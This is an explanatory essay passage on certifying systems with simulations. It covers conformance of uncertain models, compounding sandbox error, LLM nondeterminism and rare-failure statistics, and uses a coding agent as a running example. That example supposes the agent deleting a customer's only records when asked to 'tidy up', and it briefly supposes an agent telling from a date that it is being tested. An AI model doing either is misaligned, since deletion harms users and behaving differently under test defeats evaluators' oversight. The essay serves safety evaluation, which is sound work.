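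Conformance is sufficient because if the model's set contains everything the target can do and does not touch the unsafe set, then nothing the target can do is unsafe. Conformance is also necessary if every safety property is to carry over. Suppose the target can reach a position that the model's set leaves out. If someone declared that position unsafe, the model would pass the check while the target failed. A model that does not conform can still be right about one safety property, but passing the check does not guarantee that it is.

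A single deterministic run produces one output at each moment, so its reachable set is a single point. To be reachset-conformant, the model's reachable set must contain every output the real system can produce. If the real system can produce more than one output at a given moment, the model cannot be reachset-conformant, however accurate it is on average.

Reachset conformance compares the model and the real system one moment at a time, which is too weak for some claims. Suppose a model allows a warning light to be red for two seconds or green for two seconds, and the real light can also change from red to green after one second. In each second, both red and green are possible in the model and in reality, so the model is reachset-conformant. But the claim that the light never changes is true only in the model.

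In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) compare this condition with two stricter ones. Trace conformance requires that the model can produce every complete sequence of outputs that the target can, so claims about the order of events also transfer. Simulation conformance, the strictest, also requires the internal states to match, which an engineer can check only if she can measure them. "The agent never deletes a file before backing it up" is a claim about order, so a developer would need trace conformance for it, unless the recorded output at each moment already includes whether a backup exists.

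### A cart that brakes before a wall

A deterministic model can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, a warehouse cart travels at 10 m/s towards a wall and starts to brake 11 m away from it. The engineer's model has the cart slowing by 5 m/s every second. A vehicle with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a* stops after *v*²/(2*a*), which is 100/10 = 10 m here. In the model, the cart therefore stops 1 m short of the wall, and every run of the simulation gives the same result.

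Suppose the real cart's deceleration varies between 4.4 and 5.6 m/s², depending on the load, the tyres and the floor. The stopping distance then ranges from 100/11.2 = 8.9 m to 100/8.8 = 11.4 m. In the worst case, the cart hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

The deterministic model is accurate on average. If every deceleration between 4.4 and 5.6 m/s² is equally likely, the average stopping distance is 10.05 m, almost exactly what the model predicts. But the cart needs a deceleration of at least 4.55 m/s² to stop in time, and about one braking in eight falls short of that. Lützow and colleagues explain that engineers generally fit deterministic models to minimize the average prediction error, so the models describe the system well on average but don't bound how far it can deviate from their predictions.

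To make the model conform, the engineer replaces the single deceleration of 5 with the range from 4.4 to 5.6. One second after the cart starts braking, the old model puts it at 7.5 m, and the new model puts it anywhere from 7.2 to 7.8 m. The formula has not changed, and each deceleration still gives exactly one stopping distance. The model has become nondeterministic only because the engineer no longer treats the deceleration as known.

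| Speed | Assumed deceleration | Stopping distance | Certificate for a wall at 11 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | exactly 5 m/s² | 10.0 m | granted, wrongly |
| 10 m/s | 4.4 to 5.6 m/s² | 8.9 to 11.4 m | refused |
| 9.8 m/s | 4.4 to 5.6 m/s² | 8.6 to 10.9 m | granted |
| 9.8 m/s | 4.0 to 6.0 m/s² | 8.0 to 12.0 m | refused |

With the enlarged model, the engineer must refuse the certificate at 10 m/s but can grant it at 9.8 m/s. The cart has to run 2 per cent slower, but the certified claim then holds for every braking in the stated range.

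### How much uncertainty to add

In practice, the engineer has to use measurements to find the range from 4.4 to 5.6. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) describe how in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. She starts with an ordinary deterministic model and adds uncertain quantities, each confined to a bounded set. She then chooses these bounded sets so that the reachable sets are as small as possible but still contain every measured output. In the cart example, she would record the real cart braking several times and widen the range of decelerations until it accounted for every recording.

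She wants the smallest such sets because larger ones make certification harder. The last row of the table uses a range of 4.0 to 6.0 m/s², which is wider than the real one. The model still conforms, but the cart must slow to about 9.3 m/s to be certified. If she allowed for brakes that might not work at all, the model would conform to almost any cart but could not certify any cart at any speed.

For the coding agent, the company could adopt the most cautious model available, in which the agent can do anything its permissions allow. This model conforms however the language model behaves, as long as the permission system works. It supports a certificate that the agent will not delete a database it has no access to, but it cannot support any claim about the files the agent is allowed to change, which are the files customers want it to work on. A narrower model would have to rule out some permitted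 actions, and the company has no measured range of agent behavior, comparable to the range of decelerations, to justify doing so.

The engineer cannot prove that her model conforms by collecting more measurements because, as Lützow and Althoff point out, a finite number of samples lets her check conformance only for those samples. A single measurement outside the predicted set shows that the model does not conform, but even after a thousand measurements inside the set, the next could fall outside it. For example, the cart might brake at 4.2 m/s² the first time somebody spills oil.

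Both 2026 papers therefore offer probabilistic guarantees. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* derives bounds on the probability that a model fitted to measured behaviour also covers behaviour not yet measured. The bounds are distribution-free, meaning that the engineer need not assume the measurements follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, the fitted models covered new behaviour more reliably than those from two simpler methods, and their uncertainty sets were similar in size or smaller.

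The engineer can get such a guarantee without knowing the shape of the distribution. Suppose the engineer has measured 99 brakings and the next one takes place under the same conditions. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the new one is weaker than all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 100. This holds only if the conditions stay the same, so it doesn't cover the day of the oil spill unless spills were as common during the measurements as they are in use. The measurements also have to come from the real cart, because further runs of the simulation can't show how the real brakes vary.

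In the other paper, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues extend the guarantee to machines built from several parts, and test their method on a car's braking system. They prove that if the models of the parts are reachset-conformant, so is the model made by connecting them, whether the parts work in sequence, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The statistical guarantees combine as well. If a machine has five subsystems, each with four versions, an engineer can therefore analyse 5 × 4 = 20 separate parts instead of 4⁵ = 1,024 complete machines. With deterministic models, the errors in the models of the parts add up in ways that are hard to bound, and engineers may discover an unsafe combination only in late testing, when a redesign is expensive.

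### What a failing run shows and a passing run does not

A simulation run follows one path through the reachable set. If the target could take that path and it leads into the unsafe set, then the target can fail, however many other runs pass. A passing run shows only that one path is safe, so the target might still fail on another.

A conformant model usually allows some things that the target cannot do, so some of its failures will be false alarms. The run in which the cart brakes at 4.0 m/s² and hits the wall is a false alarm if the real brakes never get that weak. The engineer should check whether the conditions in a failing run can occur before she redesigns the cart. She also needs evidence to dismiss the failure, because "the brakes are never that weak" is a claim about the target.

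Suppose that in one of 10,000 sandbox runs, the coding agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records after a simulated user asks it to "tidy up". If a real user might write that, and the real tools would have carried out the command, this run refutes the claim that the agent will not delete users' data, even though the other 9,999 runs had no deletion. One run doesn't show how often the agent would delete data, but the 10,000 runs together can help to estimate the rate if they resemble real use.

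In one apparent exception, an engineer can certify the cart at 9.8 m/s with a single run by setting the deceleration to 4.4 m/s². Weaker braking always means a longer stopping distance, so if the cart stops in time at 4.4, it also stops in time at every higher value. This reasoning rules out the other failures, and the run only supplies the stopping distance in the worst case. Requests to a language model usually can't be ranked this way. Nobody can name the most dangerous request a user might make and be sure that an agent that handles it safely will handle all the others safely too.

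### When a deterministic model is harmless

Deterministic models are still useful despite these problems. Lee advises engineers to use determinism whenever they can. In several situations, a deterministic model carries little risk.

A deterministic model can most clearly be trusted when a system's builders have kept its variations away from the outputs that matter, as they do with digital chips. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a short program that accepts a whole number and reduces it to 1,000 if it is larger than that. If the result is positive, the program adds 1,000 and raises an alarm if the total is negative. Adding two positive numbers on a computer can give a negative total, because whole numbers wrap around to negative values when they get too large. Here the total can never exceed 2,000, so no correct run raises the alarm for any of the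 roughly four billion numbers the program can accept. This one deterministic argument covers every input because the machine follows the program almost perfectly, and only a hardware fault or other software interfering with the computer's memory could set off the alarm.

A deterministic model is also safe to use when the margin is larger than the variation. If the wall were 12 m away, the cart would stop in time even with the weakest brakes, and the simple prediction of 10 m would lead to the right decision. But as with Lee's feedback controller, the engineer has to know roughly how much the real system varies, so she is still relying on the nondeterministic model, even if she never wrote it down.

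Some questions concern only the average. A company estimating how much energy a fleet of carts will use in a year can work with typical values, because high and low values largely cancel out over many journeys. It should not use the same model to decide how close the carts may drive to a wall.

Engineers can also rely on a deterministic model if the system detects departures from it. Lee describes Ptides, a design for networks of computers that control machinery. Each event carries a time stamp *T*, and the computers are supposed to handle events in the order of their stamps. The engineer assumes limits on the computing time (*C*), the network delay (*L*) and the error between clocks (*E*). A computer waits until its own clock has passed *T* + *C* + *L* + *E* before handling the event, by which time any event with an earlier stamp should have arrived. As long as the assumed limits hold, there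 is only one possible order. If an event with an earlier stamp arrives late, one of the limits must have been wrong, and the system can treat this as a fault and respond, for example by switching to a safe mode.

A deterministic simulation helps developers find out why something went wrong. A developer can exactly replay the run in which the company's agent deleted the records if the company saved the random numbers and tool responses from that run and the software otherwise behaves the same way each time. She can then change one instruction and see whether the agent deletes the records again. To find out whether the fix works more generally, she has to vary the random numbers, the wording of the request and the order of events.

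## How small errors in a simulated environment add up over a long task

A conformant sandbox can produce every reply the real tools might give, but it may produce some too often or too rarely. One wrong reply may do little harm to a test, but the company's coding agent makes about 100 tool calls in a task, and each reply affects what it does next. A sandbox that is nearly right at every call could therefore still give a misleading deletion rate.

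### From one reply to a whole task

Suppose a real database answers a command with "done" 97 per cent of the time, "permission denied" 2 per cent of the time and "timed out" 1 per cent of the time. The simulated database answers "done" 98 per cent of the time and "permission denied" 2 per cent of the time, and never times out. Statisticians measure this difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two databases' probabilities for any reply or group of replies. Here the distance is 0.01, because the largest difference is one percentage point.

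In symbols, the distance between two sources *P* and *Q* is

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = 1 − Σ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)),

where the maximum runs over all events *A* and the sum over all single replies *x*. The sum is the overlap between the sources. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each reply and add them up, which gives 0.97 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.99 for the database. Identical sources have a distance of 0, and sources with no reply in common have a distance of 1.

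Let *e* be the largest distance between real and simulated replies at any call, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The agent is the same program in both settings, so in the same situation it chooses each action with the same probability, and only the replies can differ.

1. After one call, the possible real runs and the possible simulated runs overlap by at least 1 − *e*.
2. Each further call preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of that overlap. After *T* calls, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − *e*)ᵀ.
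3. The distance is one minus the overlap, so the distance between real and simulated runs is at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ.
4. "The agent deletes a user's data" is an event, so its probability in real use differs from its probability in the sandbox by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ.

This limit is at most *Te*, because the chance of a divergence somewhere in the task cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each call. The table gives the largest possible gap in percentage points.

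| Largest error per call (*e*) | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 | nearly 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The company wanted to claim that its agent deletes data in fewer than 0.1 per cent of tasks. If that is true in the sandbox and *e*, the sandbox's error at each call, is 0.001, the real rate could be as high as about 9.6 per cent, or about 96,000 deletions in a million tasks. To keep the gap between the sandbox rate and the real rate to 0.01 percentage points in tasks of 1,000 calls, the error at each call would have to be about one in ten million.

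### The simulation lemma

A closely related bound in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to limit how far the total reward that a policy earns in an imperfect model can differ from what the same policy earns in the real environment. The lemma covers deletion as a special case, where the "reward" is 1 at the end of any run in which the agent has deleted data and 0 otherwise.

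The overlap argument above comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which uses it to improve the original lemma. The usual proof adds an error of the same size at every step, so over a long enough run its total for misplaced probability exceeds the possible maximum of 100 per cent. With *e* at 0.001, the sum *Te* reaches 200 per cent after 2,000 steps, whereas the overlap argument gives 86 per cent.

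Nobody can improve the new bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. The example has two environments, and a run starts in the first of two states. In one environment the run stays there for ever, while in the other it moves to the second state with probability *e* at each step and never returns. For example, a sandbox might never lose data, while each real call has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the data for good. After 100 real calls, the chance of a loss would be 9.5 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from training better simulators, since a cleverer analysis of the gap will not help.

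Errors matter even more when a developer uses the sandbox to choose between agents. Suppose the company tests several versions and releases the one with the lowest simulated deletion rate. The sandbox may have understated that version's deletion rate and overstated a better one's. The released version's real deletion rate could then exceed the best version's by up to twice the gap, or 19 percentage points for 100 calls at *e* = 0.001, by an argument that Lobel and Parr give for policies trained in a model.

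### Why the real gap may be much smaller

The bound is a worst case, in which every error makes deletion more likely and no later event repairs the damage. Most errors in a sandbox are not like that. For example, if a simulated search tool lists the same files in a different order, the agent may read them in that order and still finish the task in the same way.

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a version of the lemma that takes this into account. It weights each one-step error by how much it changes the reward expected later and by how often the policy reaches the situation where it occurs. Suppose that only one in 100 of the sandbox's wrong replies affects the chance of a deletion, and that each of those changes it by 10 percentage points. Over 100 calls with *e* at 0.001, the gap is then at most 100 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001,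 or 0.01 percentage points, which is almost a thousand times smaller than the worst case.

The company would still need evidence for those figures, and there is some reason to expect worse ones. Sandbox builders are most likely to leave out rare replies, such as one showing a half-finished backup or a folder that is actually a link to another folder. These replies could also lead a careful agent to delete the wrong thing.

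### How a developer might measure the error

For tools, the developer can replay some of the agent's sandbox calls on the real tools, using a disposable account in the same condition, and compare the replies. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulation, so she can estimate that error from a representative sample of sandbox calls and doesn't have to find the worst case. This method fails for simulated users because nobody can put a real customer into the same situation thousands of times.

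Another approach is to ask a judge to tell real runs from simulated ones. The judge sees one run, which is equally likely to be real or simulated, and guesses where it came from. The best strategy is always to name the source that produces that run more often. Such a judge is right with probability ½ Σ max(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)), where *x* now stands for a whole run. The larger and smaller probabilities together add up to 2, and the smaller ones add up to the overlap, 1 − *d*. The larger ones therefore add up to 1 + *d*, and the best possible judge is right with probability

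(1 + *d*)/2.

A good score by any judge therefore puts a lower limit on the distance. If someone identifies 60 per cent of runs correctly, over enough runs to rule out luck, *d* is at least 0.2. But a judge who does no better than chance puts no upper limit on *d*, because a better judge might have succeeded. For example, real replies might contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, while simulated replies contain random digits. A person skimming the text will be right half the time, but a program that recalculates the checksum will almost always be right. So a single judge's failure, including in OpenAI's test of simulated tools, doesn't show that *d* is small.

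Very small errors are also hard to detect by counting correct guesses. At *e* = 0.001, the best judge of single replies is right 50.05 per cent of the time, and it would take about four million guesses to reliably distinguish that score from chance. If *e* were one in ten million, it would take some 400 trillion. Errors are easier to detect over whole runs. At a distance of 0.095, the best judge is right 54.8 per cent of the time, which would be distinguishable from chance after several hundred guesses. Some errors are easier still to detect, such as when the sandbox never produces a certain kind of reply. If one in 1,000 real replies is of that kind, 3,000 real replies have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the developer can add it to the sandbox if she recognises it.

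She also has to decide which differences count. If the sandbox's clock is set to last year, every reply that contains a date differs from the real one. The distance is then 1 and the bound is useless, even though the date may have no effect on deletion. If she groups together replies that differ only in their dates, the bound holds only if the agent treats all the replies in a group alike. That assumption is false if the agent uses the date to work out that it is in a test.

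People who train simulators from data often complain that errors compound badly, although in theory they grow only in proportion to the number of steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the likely cause is that the one-step error is not of the kind the theory requires. The theory assumes a small error in total variation, which is hard to estimate or minimise directly, so developers often use other measures. A simulator of a robot arm might, for instance, place the hand within a millimetre of its true position at every step. But if it never gives exactly the right position, the total variation distance is 1, and the bound no longer limits the gap between the simulation and the real system. The size of that gap then depends on whether the millimetre errors grow over later steps.

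### Chaos and errors in the equations

Small errors in the starting conditions do grow in a chaotic system, such as the colliding balls when modelled as springs. This growth is the butterfly effect. *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, an abstract for a talk on machines controlled by computers, lists chaos among the limits that no modelling technique can overcome.

A simulation can also start from exactly the right place but follow slightly wrong equations. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call this structural model error and argue that it is a worse problem than an error in the starting point. Their example is an imaginary pond of fish. Let *r* be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that next week's value will be 4*r*(1 − *r*), a formula known as the logistic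 map. If *u* stands for *r*(1 − *r*), the modeller's rule is 4*u* and the true rule is 3.92*u* + 0.32*u*². Over a single week, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 for the same starting value.

The table follows a pond that starts one-fifth full. The middle column changes only the starting value, and the last column changes only the rule.

| Week | Modeller's rule from 0.200 | Modeller's rule from 0.201 | True rule from 0.200 |
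|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who knows the true rule can cope with chaos by giving probabilities. She runs the rule from many starting values that fit her measurements and reports how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting values, once with the true rule and once with the modeller's, and sorted the results into 32 equal ranges. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the modeller was confident of outcomes that would not happen. They then repeated the calculation from 2,048 randomly chosen situations. The modeller's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half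 they were about as wrong as in the original example.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were not reliable enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set its odds and played against nine gamblers who had no extra information. Each gambler staked a tenth of his money on outcomes within a certain range of odds, and seven of the nine increased their money at least tenfold. The casino could protect itself by never giving an outcome a probability below 20 per cent, but with that limit the forecasts could not be used to certify a failure rate of one in 1,000.

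### How general the problem is

A small structural error in a model can ruin its predictions. This is called the "hawkmoth effect", a play on the butterfly effect of chaos theory. To show that it isn't limited to fish ponds, Frigg and colleagues use the mathematical idea of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its possible histories only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, and that some cannot be approximated by a system that has it. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model, one in which effects are not simply proportional to causes, should have to argue that the model is structurally stable. They say they know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts go wrong whenever stability is missing, but they present the claim as plausible.

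Critics of climate models have mainly targeted detailed projections, including a British project that forecast the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that the critics argue by analogy from an example, and that differences between the example and climate models weaken the argument. They consider most of the critics' claims overstated.

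In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) dispute the mathematical step. A system can lack structural stability even if small changes to its equations don't cause errors that grow as they do in chaos. A pendulum without friction swings forever, but the slightest friction eventually brings it to rest, so the frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable. Yet someone who ignores a little friction can still predict the next few swings very well. Nabergall and colleagues also object to judging how close two models are by their error over one step. For example, a forecast that a room will warm up and a forecast that it will cool down agree almost perfectly over the next second.

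Nabergall and colleagues accept that failures like the pond's sometimes occur, and hold that modellers have to check for them case by case. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms and restate their claim as a conditional. They hold that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can give probabilities fit for decisions. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology, since *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that writers sometimes use "hawkmoth effect" a bit loosely.

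The critics seem right about how far the argument reaches. The pond example proves that a model can be very accurate over one step and still give disastrous probabilities a few steps later. It doesn't prove that this is common, and without that proof the result can't be extended to nonlinear models in general. But Frigg and colleagues' demand for an argument is reasonable when someone wants to certify a machine. A person who asks others to rely on a simulation should be able to say why its small errors will stay small, even if they do in most simulations.

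Frigg and colleagues also accept that some predictions remain reliable despite the errors. The fish population will stay between zero and the pond's capacity whatever the errors, and after 16 and 32 weeks the two sets of probabilities began to look alike again, though they warn against expecting this of other systems. The company with the coding agent likewise needs only an overall deletion rate, which may be right even if the sandbox's predictions for individual runs are very poor.

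The sandbox probably contains both kinds of error. If a simulated database gives the right replies with almost the right frequencies, *e* is small and the bound holds however sensitive the agent is, because the proof does not depend on how the agent reacts. Simulated users are more like the modeller's rule for the pond. They may never phrase a request exactly as a real customer would, which would make *e* large. The effect of these errors would then depend on whether small differences in wording change what the agent does.

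The company can check for this by rewording requests and comparing deletion rates. If a slight rewording raises the rate from zero to one in 500, the company cannot use the sandbox to support a claim of one in 1,000 until someone finds out which wording real customers use. If the rate hardly changes, the company has some evidence that such differences are harmless.

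## How many simulated runs are needed when failures are rare and outputs vary

The company needs many runs to compare deletion rates if deletions are rare. The agent may also handle the same task differently each time, so one success doesn't guarantee the next.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request always gets the same answer.

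Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

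Rounding can make a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

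When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller language model, the new version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent.

Even an ordinary server is deterministic if every customer's request counts as an input, because the same requests, grouped the same way, always produce the same answers. But a customer sees only her own request, so the other requests are random from her point of view.

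*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers to the same request diverged when the server reused stored calculations from earlier text, even though each request was sent alone so that batching could not vary. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A company that runs its sandbox on different serving software from its product may therefore be measuring the wrong failure rate.

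*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes. The probabilities hardly varied when close to 0 or 1, but varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Batching is therefore unlikely to directly change the chance of a very improbable step, such as a sudden delete command, by much. It could still change an ordinary choice earlier in the task, such as which file to open first, and so lead the agent into a different situation.

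An agent's tools also add variation, because a search may return new results or a busy server may time out. The language model can change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may update a model without notice while keeping its name, and that OpenAI includes a "fingerprint" with its answers to help customers track such changes.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, makes a test repeatable but hides the variation between runs. If a prompt leads to a deletion in 1 per cent of runs, about 99 seeds in 100 are harmless, and a developer who fixes one of those can repeat the test a thousand times and get the same pass each time. She would do better to use a different seed for each run and save it so that she can replay any failure.

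Testing at temperature zero can also change the failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent probability of picking a harmful command at some step. At temperature zero it never picks that command, but if the probability were 60 per cent, it would always pick it. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias a measurement. In one true-or-false example, lowering it moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Testing at temperature zero is therefore fair only for a product that customers will also use at temperature zero.

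### Repeating one case and covering many

If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, all of *n* independent runs pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A prompt that fails 1 per cent of the time passes a single run 99 per cent of the time. A hundred runs have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one failure, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

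*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same formula to the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. It describes a program that gets a given input either always right or always wrong, so its failures look random only because the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably. A language model's inputs are also unpredictable, but its output can vary even when the input is the same.

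The difference affects how a developer should allocate her runs. Two agents might both delete data in 1 per cent of tasks overall, but agent A has a 1 per cent chance of doing so on every prompt, while agent B always does so on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. The table gives the chance that 100 runs will reveal the problem.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, run 100 times | 63% | 1% |
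| 100 different prompts, run once each | 63% | 63% |

The same holds when the developer wants to estimate the rate. If she draws *m* prompts at random and runs each of them *k* times, the variance of her estimate is

*V*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*),

where *V* is the variance of the failure rate from one prompt to another and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More repeats reduce only the second term. With a fixed number of runs, she therefore gets the best estimate of the overall rate by running as many different prompts as possible, once each.

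The company might make its 10,000 runs by repeating 100 prompts 100 times each. If one request in 1,000 is certain to lead to a deletion, the 100 prompts have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one, whereas 10,000 different prompts would almost certainly include several. Repeats are still useful for a prompt that is dangerous in itself, or one that a customer will run every night.

### The rule of three

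When a test ends without a failure, the developer can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. She looks for the highest rate that would have had at least a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean result:

1. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
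3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3.
4. The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a simulation produces no failures in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 runs, the limit is about 0.03 per cent, which would still allow about 300 failures in a million tasks.

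| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The company's 10,000 runs are therefore more than enough to support its claim of fewer than one deletion in 1,000 tasks, at least in the sandbox. They would support the claim even with four deletions, because a rate of one in 1,000 would produce four or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. With one deletion, the upper limit would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 470 in a million.

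Developers often report a clean result without giving an upper limit on the true failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a study that found no misgrading by a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 930. The paper also cites OpenAI's system card for its language model GPT-6 Astra, which reports the share of samples with one kind of misbehaviour as 0.0 per cent. A reader needs the number of samples to calculate an upper limit from such a figure.

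The rule of three doesn't give the probability that the next million tasks will go well. For that, one needs some opinion about the failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer should expect if she starts with no opinion at all. After a failure-free test of length *t*₀, she should give a probability of

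*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

to a further period *t* without failure. The chance of surviving another period as long as the test is therefore only 50:50. If we count tasks instead of hours, an agent with 10,000 clean tasks behind it has about a 1 per cent chance of completing the next million without a deletion.

Someone with good reasons to expect a safe system may be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the test is much shorter than the required period of safe operation, nearly all the confidence comes from those reasons. In their example, an observer who wants a median of a million hours before the first failure, but tests for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in that median before the test starts.

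### What the calculation assumes

The runs have to be independent. If a developer generates 10,000 tasks from 200 templates, and the agent handles all the tasks from the same template alike, she has only 200 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1.5 per cent, fifty times the limit for 10,000 independent runs.

The test must also have the same mix of cases as real use. Suppose the agent deletes data only when someone asks it to clean up a folder, and such requests make up 1 per cent of the sandbox tasks but 5 per cent of real ones. The limit for real use is then five times higher, at 0.15 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

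If the developer's checks miss half of all deletions, the limit doubles to 0.06 per cent. She has to restart the count whenever she changes the agent because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, repairing one fault can introduce another, and only a long period without failures can show that it didn't. She also can't rely on a clean record if she got it by testing new versions until one passed. An agent with a deletion rate of 0.03 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,000 runs. If she tested 20 versions with that rate, at least one would probably pass.

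Even if all these assumptions hold, the limit applies to the sandbox. Let *d* be the largest possible gap between the deletion rate in the sandbox and the rate in real use. The limit on the real rate is then

3/*n* + *d*.

If *d* is 1 percentage point, 10,000 clean runs give a limit of 1.03 per cent, and three million lower it only to 1.0001 per cent. Once 3/*n* is well below *d*, the company should spend its money on a more faithful sandbox.

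### The limits for aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this requirement is less strict than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

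Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test, by running it, a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every ten billion hours on average, so the expected wait for a failure with one copy on test is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies the wait is 114 years, and they say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

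Finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement may not save engineers enough time. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also describe diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

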